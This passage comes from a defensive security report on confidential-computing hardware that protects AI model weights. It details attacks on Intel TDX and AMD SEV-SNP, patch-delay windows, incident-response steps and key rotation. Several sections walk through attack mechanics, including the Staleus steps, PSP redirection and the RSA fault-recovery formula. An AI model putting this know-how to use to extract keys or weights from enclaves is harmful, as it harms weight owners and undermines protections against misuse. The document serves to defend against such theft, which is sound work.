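The researchers' reply concerns what customers buy the hardware for. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and a provider can always touch its own machines. They list three ways in which an attacker could get the access that DDRop needs:

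- A technician, administrator or contractor with access to the server racks installs the interposer.
- Someone plants it, or swaps in a modified memory module, while the equipment is in transit or during its setup.
- A government or police force compels access to the hardware.

Only the first of these involves an insider at the data centre. A cloud company could vet its staff perfectly and still receive a server that somebody had altered during shipping.

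Chuang and colleagues also consider hosts who own the machine. Many blockchain networks let anyone join with a computer at home, as long as it passes attestation. These networks use the hardware specifically to avoid trusting the operator, but the manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security. *TEE.fail*, a summary from Georgia Tech, where part of the team works, lists training proprietary AI models among the other uses of TEEs.

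The security technologist Bruce Schneier sided with the researchers. He granted that the attacks need physical access, but called this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", in a comment reproduced in the forum thread *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A participant in the thread replied that people want enclaves to resist both physical attacks and malicious software, and that enclaves should still be suitable for resisting the latter.

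Both sides describe the hardware the same way but disagree about whether a documented exclusion is enough when the product's main selling point is that customers need not trust the host. The manufacturers' position is defensible for an owner who keeps a model in a reputable cloud, as long as the owner assumes that the cloud company's staff and suppliers could defeat the protection.

The position is much less reassuring to an owner who sends weights to a customer's premises, where the customer can install a $159 device without permission. Some operators have begun to accept only processors that a trusted party has confirmed are in a secure building, but a weight owner who distrusts the customer usually won't accept that the customer's own server room meets this condition.

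## Flaws that updates repair and how long repair takes, 2023 to 2026

Unlike memory-bus attacks, which need a circuit board inside the server, many attacks run entirely in software, and the manufacturer can usually stop them with an update. The update helps a weight owner only after someone finds and reports the flaw, the manufacturer writes a fix, the host installs it, and key release services start refusing machines without it. In three cases from this period with known dates, eight to twelve months passed between the private report and public disclosure. Intel's default settings can now add another year.

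### Downfall

On 8 August 2023 Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, disclosed Downfall, a flaw in how Intel processors run "gather" instructions, which collect values from scattered places in memory. The processor could briefly pass leftover data from another program on the same core to such an instruction. An attacker could then recover the data from traces in the cache, as in Foreshadow. An ordinary program could use the flaw to steal keys from other users of the same machine, and the attack also recovered SGX sealing keys.

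The affected chips dated back to Intel's Core processors of 2015 and included many Xeon processors in cloud data centres. Intel had sold chips with the flaw for about seven years before Moghimi reported it, and the report then stayed private for nearly 12 months. During that time Intel was still requiring hosts to install the patch for the ÆPIC Leak. Some machines that installed it regained their trusted rating while they were vulnerable to Downfall, which Intel already knew about.

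Intel had improved one step since the ÆPIC Leak. On the day Downfall was disclosed, a service could request reference data that marked machines without the patch as out of date. Intel's own attestation service was due to make the change for everyone later in the year. At first, Intel's server returned either the new data or the old data for the same processor type, depending on whether the request wrote the processor's code in upper or lower case.

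### How Intel's grace period grew to a year

Intel now offers two main editions of its reference data. The "early" edition includes each recovery from the day of disclosure. The "standard" edition follows 12 months later, and a service receives it unless it asks for something else. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives these dates for the three latest recoveries as of June 2026:

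| Recovery | Disclosure and early data | Default data |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Recovery 21 fixes errors in the TDX module, the trusted Intel firmware that manages confidential VMs. The errors allowed reads and writes outside the proper range of memory, and every TDX processor on Intel's list needs the fix. Until 10 February 2027, a key release service that uses the default data will rate a machine without this fix as up to date if it has the earlier fixes. To refuse such a machine sooner, the weight owner must ensure the service requests the early data.

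The default can lag behind the early data by several recoveries. In March 2026 it still reflected recovery 18, from November 2024, while the early data reflected recovery 21. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's support forum, explains that a service can also request an edition in between by its number. This suits, for example, a service whose hosts have installed recovery 20 but not yet 21.

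The delay used to be much shorter. An older Intel guide gives it as six to eight weeks, although Intel could extend it, as it did for the ÆPIC Leak. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), a post by the confidential computing company Fortanix, describes how the delay grew. Valid editions were once at most six weeks apart. Intel kept the old data valid for six months for the recovery of 12 March 2024, and extended this to 12 months for the recovery of 12 November 2024.

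Intel introduced grace periods for early SGX. At that time, services often could not update their customers' machines, and Intel set one deadline for everyone. Each service now checks attestations itself and can set its own deadline. According to Scott_R_Intel, the 12-month gap and the choice of editions are meant "to maximize customer choice and flexibility".

The long default affects only services whose developers never set the option, and it gives them the weakest protection available. The original reason for waiting also applies poorly to model weights, because the owner chooses a limited number of hosts and can tell each one to install a patch before the next release.

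Beekman also pointed out that a verifier relying only on Intel's signature could not tell the editions apart, because Intel signs both and both are valid at the same time. The verifier might therefore receive the older edition without knowing, and a host could put off a patch for 12 months after disclosure while its attestations kept passing. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of current recovery numbers. Verifiers can now check that their data are recent enough, but only if their developers add the check. Fortanix sells software in this field and has an interest in urging the change, though Intel's notice confirms how the editions work.

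Intel's verification library also had a bug that affected recoveries 18 and 20. The library sometimes left advisories out of a machine's list of security advisories. The overall status remained correct, but a policy that refused machines by advisory number could have accepted some that it should have refused. Intel released a fix in late 2025.

The update itself can be quick, because the host can replace the TDX module without restarting the machine if its hypervisor supports this. Other fixes on the same list take longer because they need a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer and a full restart.

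### AMD's versioned keys

AMD also ties attestation to version numbers. Each SEV-SNP processor signs its attestations with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which it computes from a secret unique to the chip and the versions of its trusted components. In simplified form, if D is a function that derives keys:

Attestation key = D(chip secret, boot loader version, trusted operating system version, SEV firmware version, microcode version)

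An update to any of these components gives the chip a new key. As in Intel's chain, firmware can compute the keys of versions older than itself but not of newer ones. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and component versions, so a verifier that checks the signature also learns which versions the key belongs to. The host can make the machine report an older version than it runs, but not a newer one.

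AMD lists the minimum values in its security notices, and the verifier compares them with the attestation. For example, AMD's notice on the StackWarp attack, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, requires a microcode value of at least 56 (hexadecimal) on the main Zen 4 server chips. This value matches the last two digits of the fixed microcode's version, 0x0A101156. The StackWarp researchers' Zen 4 test machine ran version 0x0A101148, so its value would be 48, and a service with the new minimum would refuse it.

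The minimum differs between chip families and between components, so a policy needs a separate entry for each. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the notice on Fabricked, sets the SEV firmware minimum at 5 for Zen 5 servers and 1C for Zen 4. A weight owner can enforce each minimum on the day AMD publishes it, with no grace period to override. But the service will keep accepting the old version until someone edits the policy.

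### Attacks through AMD's internal network

Researchers published at least six software attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. In all of them the attacker controls the hypervisor, as a host normally does. Four are from ETH Zurich and exploit the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects its cores, memory and other parts.

SEV-SNP relies on a small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), to create confidential VMs and sign their attestations. When the server starts SEV-SNP, the PSP fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and who may write to it. The PSP is trustworthy, but its reads and writes cross a network, and the host can change some of that network's settings. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) examined whether an attacker could misuse SEV-SNP's software interface. The new attacks instead change the hardware settings beneath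 that interface.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) modified a server's BIOS so that it never locked the network's routing settings. They then redirected the PSP's writes away from memory while the PSP was filling in the table. The PSP reported success, but the table still held what the host had put there, including permission for the host to change the table later.

The host could then switch on debugging for someone else's VM, as DDRop does using a circuit board, with the same 50% chance of success per attempt. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average and took 1.59 milliseconds. Once debugging was on, the PSP would decrypt any part of the VM's memory on request, including K.

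Fabricked also forged attestations, and this worked every time. The researchers started an approved VM and copied its encrypted measurement, then started a different VM and pasted in the copy. The PSP signed an attestation that described the approved software, and a host could use that attestation to obtain K, as with DDRop.

The researchers tested Fabricked only on the EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 server chip, because they had no suitable motherboard for older generations, but AMD's notice also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. They could not run the same experiments on Intel's chips, whose routing is undocumented, so the lack of a similar attack on TDX is only weak evidence that TDX is safe from one.

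Staleus, by Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, needs only the hypervisor and leaves the BIOS alone. The PSP normally checks the processor's caches before it uses main memory. The researchers found a setting that stops it from checking. The attack proceeds in four steps:

1. The host starts a VM with debugging allowed, saves an encrypted copy of its settings page and shuts it down.
2. The host starts the weight owner's VM, which passes attestation as usual.
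3. The host writes the saved page into the processor's cache, then asks the PSP to create a new settings page at the same address. The PSP writes to main memory and ignores the cache.
4. The cache empties into main memory and replaces the PSP's page with the host's. The host can now use the debugging commands on the owner's VM.

This worked every time on the EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and EPYC 9135, but the researchers could not reproduce it on Zen 3. They also used Staleus to insert code into a running VM and to discard the random numbers a program had requested. Discarding random numbers can weaken any key the program generates from them.

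*BREAKFAST* (2026) describes a different way for the host to corrupt the PSP's use of memory. *Mior* (2026), the latest of the four, describes an attack that sends the PSP's traffic to a device the host controls. The team used a graphics card's memory because they believe the PSP reads some values back to check them, and that memory could return them. The attack left part of the real ownership table unprotected.

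The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior let the host read and change a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, it gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one. The researchers tested the attack on an EPYC 9135 and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. The attack needs control of the BIOS and a suitable device, such as a graphics card, which servers that run AI models usually have.

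Mior worked before and after the fix for Fabricked. A weight owner who raised the minimum version promptly after Fabricked therefore still accepted machines that a host could exploit with Mior. More such flaws seem likely. Schlüter and Shinde counted about 8.6 million readable settings in one part of the Zen 5 network, and found four others that affect the PSP's traffic. They estimate that testing one block of these settings could take two and a half years if every test crashed the machine.

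### StackWarp and Skyfall

StackWarp changes what a VM does instead of reading its memory. A running program keeps temporary values and return points in a region of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks its current position there. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) reports an undocumented switch for the circuit that speeds up changes to this register. Each core can run two threads at once. If the host flips the switch from one thread while a confidential VM runs on the other, the VM's stack pointer moves by a distance the host chooses, up to 640 bytes at a time. The VM may then return to the wrong place in its program or read the wrong value.

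On an EPYC 9124, the researchers moved the pointer at exactly the intended instruction in 92 of 100 attempts and skipped a password check in 44 of 50. They found the underlying fault in all eight chips they examined, from Zen to Zen 5. In full attacks, they logged in to a VM without a password, gained administrator rights in two ways, and recovered a private RSA key.

The RSA attack needs only one faulty signature. The private key depends on two secret primes, p and q, whose product n is public. To save time, many programs compute the signature separately for each prime and then combine the results. If StackWarp spoils only the part for q, the faulty signature z is still correct for p. With the public exponent e and the encoded message h, the attacker can compute:

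p = gcd(zᵉ − h, n)

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor. Dividing n by p gives q, and the two primes give the private key. A VM with no remote login, as in NVIDIA's design, would stop the attack on the login password, but the RSA attack can target any program that signs data this way.

The Skyfall attack reads data left in the processor's cache. According to *SKYFALL*, AMD's processors predict where data sits in the cache from a short hash of its address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose an address whose hash matches that of protected data and briefly receive that data. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, made a VM fail to start, which left part of its saved state in the cache. They then recovered the contents of the VM's registers.

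The team also recovered a disk-encryption key, which decrypts a disk as K decrypts the weights. The researchers changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. According to The Hacker News, they believe a real attacker could instead step through the unmodified VM until the key appeared. Skyfall builds on a group of flaws disclosed on 8 July 2025 and exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for them. When Skyfall became public, those fixes had left a related leak open for 16 months.

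AMD leaves some older weaknesses for customers to handle in their own software. According to Zhang and colleagues, these include exposure to attacks that watch a VM's ciphertext or its use of the cache. Schlüter and colleagues cite two ciphertext attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, that recovered neural network weights and users' inputs. Requiring a minimum version does not prevent these attacks, because no update removes the weakness.

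### The delays compared

The table gives the main dates for each flaw. AMD's dates for Fabricked and Staleus are for server chips, and fixes for embedded chips came later. The dates for Staleus come from AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, whose title and affected chips match that attack. The publication date for Fabricked comes from OpenCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-54510* (2026).

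| Flaw | Private report | Manufacturer's fix | Public disclosure | Refusal of unpatched machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downfall | August 2022 | August 2023 | 8 August 2023 | On request at disclosure, by default later in 2023 |
| TDX errors in recovery 21 | 2025 at the latest | By 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | On request at disclosure, by default on 10 February 2027 |
| StackWarp | 24 March 2025 | 30 June to 15 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | When the verifier raises its minimum |
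| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 16 April 2026 | When the verifier raises its minimum |
| Staleus | September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 2026 | When the verifier raises its minimum |
| Mior | Before 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, with platform firmware due in December | November 2026 | When the verifier raises its minimum |
| Skyfall | Before 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, with platform firmware due in November | November 2026 | When the verifier raises its minimum |

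AMD released its fixes for Fabricked about four months before that flaw became public, and the microcode for StackWarp six months before that one did. During those months, a service that always required recent firmware would have refused vulnerable machines even though its operators didn't know about the flaws, but it would have accepted them if its operators had waited for a published notice before requiring the updates.

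Hosts also may not be able to install a fix on the day it is released. AMD delivers platform firmware to server makers, which then prepare their own BIOS updates, and the SGX.Fail survey found that this step often took weeks or months. For StackWarp, hosts could instead load new microcode without a BIOS update, but AMD had warned in an earlier notice that some servers need a sufficiently recent BIOS before they can load newer microcode this way. Linux distributions add further delay. In November 2026, Debian's StackWarp page, *CVE-2025-29943*, still listed the microcode packages for two releases as vulnerable, although newer branches had the fix.

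Mior became public in November 2026. AMD had dated the SEV firmware 12 August, so a host able to load it directly could have patched its machines before then. Customers who followed AMD's advice to get the separate platform firmware through a BIOS update from their server maker had to wait until December at the earliest, by which time the researchers' website already linked to the attack's source code.

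Severity ratings can also slow the response. SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* reports that AMD rated StackWarp as low severity. AMD scored Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10 and listed no effect on confidentiality, although the researchers had used it to read a VM's memory. Severity scores are lower for attacks that need high privileges on the machine. This suits an ordinary server, where few people have those privileges, but a host has them from the start. A weight owner who patches in order of severity would fix these flaws last.

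### Hosts that delay the patch

An honest host installs a patch because it also wants its machines to be secure, but a hostile host benefits from the flaw and decides when to install the fix. It can leave a machine unpatched for as long as the machine's attestations still pass, which is a year after disclosure with Intel's default data. It can also keep running a VM that received K before the service raised its minimum.

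The host may learn of a fix before the weight owner does. AMD told Zhang and colleagues that customers had received the StackWarp microcode before the disclosure, and server operators are among the first to need such updates. AMD has also published source code for versions of its SEV firmware, which helped the Fabricked team understand the PSP. A skilled host could compare old and new firmware to find what had changed, then attack machines it had not yet patched.

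A weight owner might have released a model to a host with an EPYC 9135 in January 2025. Nobody reported Fabricked to AMD for the first seven months. The fix was ready over three months later, and public disclosure followed almost five months after that. If the service raised its minimum on the day of disclosure, a hostile host could have used Fabricked for about 15 months. The machine also had the flaw behind Mior throughout that time, and the public did not learn of that flaw until November 2026, 22 months after the release.

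These dates record when researchers reported each flaw to the manufacturer, but someone may have found it earlier. Two teams independently reported Foreshadow within three weeks of each other, and anyone who found such a flaw and wanted to exploit it would have had no reason to report it. When Downfall was disclosed, users could not easily tell whether anyone had already exploited it. The weight owner therefore has to count the exposure window from the day the host could first obtain K, even if researchers reported the flaw much later.

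## What a weight owner can still do after a disclosure

When a manufacturer discloses a flaw, the weight owner has to respond without knowing whether anyone has exploited it. The owner can prevent further losses but cannot retrieve a stolen copy. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in a confidential VM designed for organisations that distrust one another. If a machine's attestation changes after participants have received data, for example because of a firmware update, nobody can recall that data. The paper calls this a general limitation of attestation-based systems and an open research problem.

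### The response in order

The order matters because an owner who sends out a new key too early may send it to a machine that still has the flaw.

1. **Stop key release.** The owner disables K in the key release service, so no further machine can obtain it, and neither can anyone with a forged attestation. This takes minutes and needs no help from the host or the manufacturer, unless a custodian runs the service.

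2. **Stop running workloads.** Machines that have already loaded the model hold readable weights, and perhaps K, in memory. Shutting them down protects whatever nobody has read yet. The host has to do this, or the approved software does it when its permission to run expires. A host that has already taken control of the VM can keep it running.

3. **Require the patched version.** The owner raises the minimum versions in the release policy and, for Intel machines, has the service request the early reference data. This protects later releases against the disclosed flaw.

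4. **Replace attestation and transport keys.** Intel issues new certificates at each recovery, and an AMD chip computes a new key from its new version numbers. Once the service rejects the old attestation keys, stolen ones no longer work there. The TEE also generates a new key pair for receiving the decryption key. This protects the next delivery, but a thief who recorded an earlier one, Enc(pk, K), can still open it with the old private key.

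5. **Re-encrypt the weights.** On its own machine, the owner chooses a new random key K′ and computes C′ = Enc(K′, W). Someone who has only K cannot decrypt C′.

6. **Re-attest.** Each machine produces new evidence of its hardware, firmware and software. Checking it keeps K′ away from machines that skipped the update.

7. **Release again.** This restores the customer's service and protects nothing. It also opens a new exposure window, because the patched machine may have flaws that nobody has reported.

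Stopping workloads has to be a separate step from patching because a patch does not always clear a machine's memory. If the host replaces the TDX module without restarting, a confidential VM that was already running can continue with the same weights in memory.

Stopping all releases also prevents honest customers from reloading the model after a restart. If the flaw affects only one manufacturer's processors, the owner can limit the disruption by stopping releases only to those processors, since a key stolen from an Intel processor cannot sign an AMD attestation.

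Requiring the patched version can exclude machines that already have the updates they need. Scott_R_Intel explained in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that Intel's early data for that recovery mistakenly marked some machines as needing a BIOS update when they should have passed after loading new microcode from the operating system. Other machines can never pass, because Intel stops looking for and fixing flaws in a processor at the end of its servicing lifetime. After the next recovery, a service that uses the newest data gets no positive result for that processor, and the host has to replace it.

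No patch fixes the memory-bus attacks, so the owner has to choose machines by who has physical access to them. After Battering RAM and WireTap, the security firm Hacken published a plan for blockchain networks that takes this approach. It says that within 48 hours a network should stop admitting new machines, allow only vetted and physically secure ones in critical roles, replace every secret that depended on attestation, and reject stale attestations. The network has to vet the machines before it issues new secrets, or it may send those secrets to the attacker.

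Replacing a stolen PCK is even harder. In the support forum thread on recovering from TEE.fail, Elod asked Intel which replacement procedures it supports and how soon verifiers would reject the old key, but the thread shows no reply.

### Key rotation in four cases

Rotating the key from K to K′ is the part of this response that most resembles a repair of the leak itself. Its effect depends on what an attacker took before the rotation.

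| Before the rotation | What the attacker can do after it | What the rotation protects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copied anything | Nothing, once every copy of K is gone | The current weights, until someone steals K′ |
| Someone copied K, and the host kept C | Decrypt C and run the model | Later versions of the model |
| Someone copied W | Run the model | Later versions of the model |
| Someone obtained K with a forged attestation | Decrypt C if they have it, and perhaps request K′ | Later versions, once the service rejects further forgeries |

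If nobody has copied the key K or the decrypted weights, rotating the key gives some protection. Destroying every copy of K makes the encrypted weights C useless, but if a copy survives in a backup or a sealed file, a later flaw could expose it to a host that kept C. The owner can destroy its own copies of K but has to rely on the host to destroy the rest.

If someone copied K and the host kept C, the attacker computes:

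W = Dec(K, C)

A thief who has the old key and the ciphertext C can decrypt the weights without the new key K′, so a stronger or faster rotation would make no difference. Rotation helps only if the thief does not have C. For example, an intruder might take the key from a host's machine but leave the much larger ciphertext behind. If the host deletes C before the intruder returns, the stolen key is useless, but the owner cannot verify the deletion.

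If someone copied the weights themselves, there is nothing left to decrypt.

The order of the steps matters because the attacker can forge attestations. An owner who rotates the key before blocking forged attestations will send the new key, K′, to the same attacker. An attacker who already has a copy of the weights, W, gains nothing more from that copy, but if they can still obtain keys this way, they will also get the next version of the model.

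If the owner later trains a new version, W₂, and encrypts it under a key K₂ chosen independently of K, a thief who has K, C and W still cannot decrypt W₂. But if the owner computed K₂ from K with a function the thief knows, the thief can compute K₂ too.

The owner usually cannot tell which of the four cases applies. Rotation takes little work compared with training a model, so it is worth doing in all of them. But a cautious owner judging how much it may have lost has to assume that K leaked and that the host still has C.

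### Why messages recover and weights do not

Encrypted messaging systems can recover from a stolen key because they have two properties. Forward secrecy means a thief who steals today's key cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means later messages become safe again after the thief loses access.

One simple design gives both. Let k(t) be the key for period t, F a one-way function, and r(t) a new random secret that the two sides agree on during that period:

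k(t + 1) = F(k(t), r(t))

Each side erases the old key after computing the new one. A thief who steals k(5) cannot reverse F to find k(4), which gives forward secrecy. If the thief did not also see r(5), they cannot compute k(6), which gives post-compromise security. In that case they can read only the messages of period 5.

The blockchain network Oasis encrypts transactions with keys that change every period. After the Battering RAM and WireTap disclosures, Oasis said that an attacker who extracted keys from one of its enclaves could not read past transactions, because the network had already erased the keys that encrypted them. This is Oasis's own account of its design, but the reasoning is sound. Secret Network relied on a single seed instead, so an attacker who extracted it could read past transactions.

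An owner could change a model's encryption key every period, but each period's ciphertext would contain the same weights, so a thief who could decrypt one of them would not need any other period's key.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each month of learning that month's key. Over two years, a messaging service with a steady flow of messages would lose 1% of them on average. The weight owner's chance of losing the whole model is:

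1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

Changing the key more often shrinks the share of messages that one theft exposes, but it would reduce the weight owner's 21% only if it also made each theft less likely.

### How long copying takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending it takes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

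The transfer takes about 4.4 hours at two bytes per weight, but a thief may not need an exact copy. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang et al., 2025) counts a model as recovered when the attacker's weights are close enough to the originals. Rounding each weight to half a byte would cut the transfer to 1.1 hours but reduce the model's accuracy somewhat.

These times matter when the attacker is an outside intruder on an honest host's machine. The intruder has to copy out either W or both K and C, and C is as large as W. A host that monitors or limits outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing a terabyte leaving.

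A dishonest host received C before the release, so it needs only K, which is 32 bytes, to decrypt C on its own equipment. It can do this without sending anything or causing unusual network traffic, so the model's size doesn't protect the owner. Even if the host did send K over the same connection, the transfer would take only about a quarter of a microsecond.

### An exposure window in days

Suppose an owner released a model on 10 August 2025 to a host with an Intel TDX machine, and the host never installs the fix in recovery 21. Intel's dates for that recovery, given earlier, determine when the key release service starts to refuse the machine:

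- With the early reference data, refusal starts on 10 February 2026, after 184 days.
- With the default data, refusal starts on 10 February 2027, after 549 days.

The owner did not know about the flaw during the first 184 days, so it could not have avoided them by changing the policy. The other 365 days result from one setting in the verifier.

Both figures assume the model stops running on the day the service starts refusing the machine. If the VM keeps running, the weights are still in its memory, and the window lasts until someone shuts the VM down.

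The shorter window protects the owner mainly from people who learn of the flaw from the disclosure. A host that could already exploit the flaw in August 2025 would gain little from another year, because in 184 days it could send out the one-terabyte model almost 2,000 times, and it needs to succeed only once. With the default data, a host that first read about the flaw in February 2026 would have a full year to develop an attack, but with the early data it would have no time if its machine had stopped running the model by then.

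### What logs can show about copying

The key release log records which processors received K, when they received it, and which versions they reported. The owner can use it to list the affected machines and calculate an exposure window for each. If no affected machine received K, and the flaw does not allow forged attestations, the owner can rule out theft through this flaw.

The log is much less useful for a machine that did receive K, because any copying happens afterwards, in the machine's memory. Software inside the VM usually cannot detect someone reading that memory from outside, and the host can edit the machine's other logs.

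A clean set of logs should therefore change the owner's estimate very little. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that a host copied the model, and that the logs would reveal one such theft in ten. If they show nothing, the chance that a theft took place is:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

The type of flaw can narrow the list of suspects. Anyone who took over the host's hypervisor, including a remote intruder, could have used a flaw that works entirely in software. Thijsman and colleagues argue that TEE.fail and Battering RAM require the organisation that owns the host to be malicious, because a compromised host system is not enough. But the organisation may be innocent, because the attacker could be a technician with access to the racks or someone who tampers with a server in transit, two examples the DDRop researchers give.

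The best evidence of a theft is the stolen model itself. Yang and colleagues describe methods for recognising a copy, including hidden signals in a model's weights or answers and questions that only that model answers in a certain way. These methods can survive ordinary further training, but they offer no strong guarantee against a thief who tries to remove them. The owner also has to find the copy first, and has nothing to test if the thief runs it privately instead of selling access to it.

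### How much a new version changes

Since rotation protects later versions, an owner may want to release the next one sooner. How much this helps depends on how the owner makes that version.

Developers usually train a large base model and then improve it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They can release several versions from one base. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

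Anyone can download the GLM models, so there is no reason to steal them, but a developer of secret models can work in the same way. If Δ is the change that post-training makes to the weights, then:

W₂ = W + Δ

Here W is the version the thief already has, so encrypting W₂ under a new key protects only Δ. Δ can still be worth a lot, as the gains in GLM-5.3 suggest. But the thief starts from the same weights as the owner and can attempt their own post-training. They can also search their copy for inputs that defeat its safeguards and try them on the new version, which may share the weakness.

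Training a new base model gives the thief much less of a head start. It also costs far more and takes longer.

### How fast stolen weights lose commercial value

A thief cannot charge much for a model when customers can download an equally good open-weight model for free. The owner of a leading model can therefore roughly estimate how long a stolen copy would keep its commercial advantage by looking at how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

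Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears.

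Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

There is some evidence that many customers could accept the open model instead, although test scores do not prove that they would. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion.

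All these gaps are shorter than the 184-day window in the example above. If the model was a leading one in August 2025 and open models caught up at a similar rate, a copy made that month would have lost most of its commercial advantage before Intel disclosed the flaw.

Some models keep their value longer. Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so someone who stole an unreleased model would have a longer lead. A model trained on a company's private data may have no open equivalent. A competitor could also save the cost of training a new model from scratch by building on stolen weights.

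### Potential for misuse

The danger from misuse depends on what a copy can do and how well others can defend against it. Cyberattacks are the best-measured example. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model for cyberattacks, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested older open models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different models and tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again.

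Someone who steals the best closed model can expect about half a year before others can download a model that is as good at hacking. After that, the theft adds less to the total danger, because other attackers have comparable models. The stolen copy remains as dangerous as before unless defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit.

Models well behind the best can still do serious damage. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

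A stolen copy also lacks the controls of a hosted service, whose operator can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The Decoder reports that AISI found users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it. The same is true of a stolen model. Yang and colleagues cite research in which further training often removed such safeguards altogether.

An owner concerned only with revenue can treat an exposure as much less serious once free models have caught up. If the model has dangerous abilities, the months before then are the most useful time the owner has left to act. The owner cannot disable the copy, but it can use its own model to find the weaknesses a thief would look for and tell the people who can fix them.

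## Limiting in advance what one flaw can expose

Because nobody can undo an exposure, a weight owner's most useful decisions come before the release. The owner can choose which machines may receive the key, how long they may run the model without renewing their permission, and whether the whole model has to leave the owner's buildings.

### Knowing which machine is asking

Memory-bus attacks require physical access to the server, and no update stops them, so a machine's location matters as much as its version number. An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential VMs, so someone could run it on a server in a basement and get a TDX attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

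The simplest remedy is an allow-list. Each processor has its own ID, which AMD puts in the attestation and Intel puts in the certificate used to verify it. The weight owner records the IDs of machines it knows to be in secure places, and the key release service refuses all others. The list also blocks most copied attestation keys, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. A thief who extracts a key from a second-hand processor can sign a false attestation, but that processor's ID will not be on the list.

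Chuang and colleagues describe allow-lists as a stricter alternative to checking that a machine is in a secure cloud, and say that several blockchain projects are introducing one or the other. The list should contain chip IDs rather than attestation keys because, as *TEE Anchor* points out, every TCB update replaces the attestation key. With a list of keys, the owner would have to register each machine again after every patch.

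An allow-list does not protect against anyone with access to a listed machine. A host with an interposer can steal the machine's key, or use DDRop to make it sign a false measurement, and either way the attestation carries an approved ID. Software attacks such as Fabricked also work on listed machines. A previous holder may have copied the key before the machine joined the list. *TEE Anchor* suggests a factory reset when the machine is installed, to replace anything the previous holder could use to forge attestations.

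### Endorsements of custody

An owner that releases a model to a large cloud company cannot inspect every server, so it has to rely on someone else to say where the machines are. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed file stating that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe how it works:

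1. The machine's owner reads its Platform Instance ID, a number that also appears in the machine's attestation certificate.
2. The owner, or a company acting for it, signs a file containing that ID, the owner's name and the dates between which the endorsement is valid.
3. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then checks the signature on the endorsement and compares the two IDs.
4. If they match, the verifier reports the owner's name, and the release policy determines whether to accept it.

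Intel does not sign these files, so each verifier has to decide whose signatures to trust. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, although a signer can revoke a certificate that covers a batch of them. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If a cloud company sold a server after two years, the buyer could pass it off as the cloud company's for three more years. A factory reset before the sale prevents this by giving the machine a new ID. Bronk and colleagues also recommend shorter validity periods, with a new endorsement at each TCB recovery.

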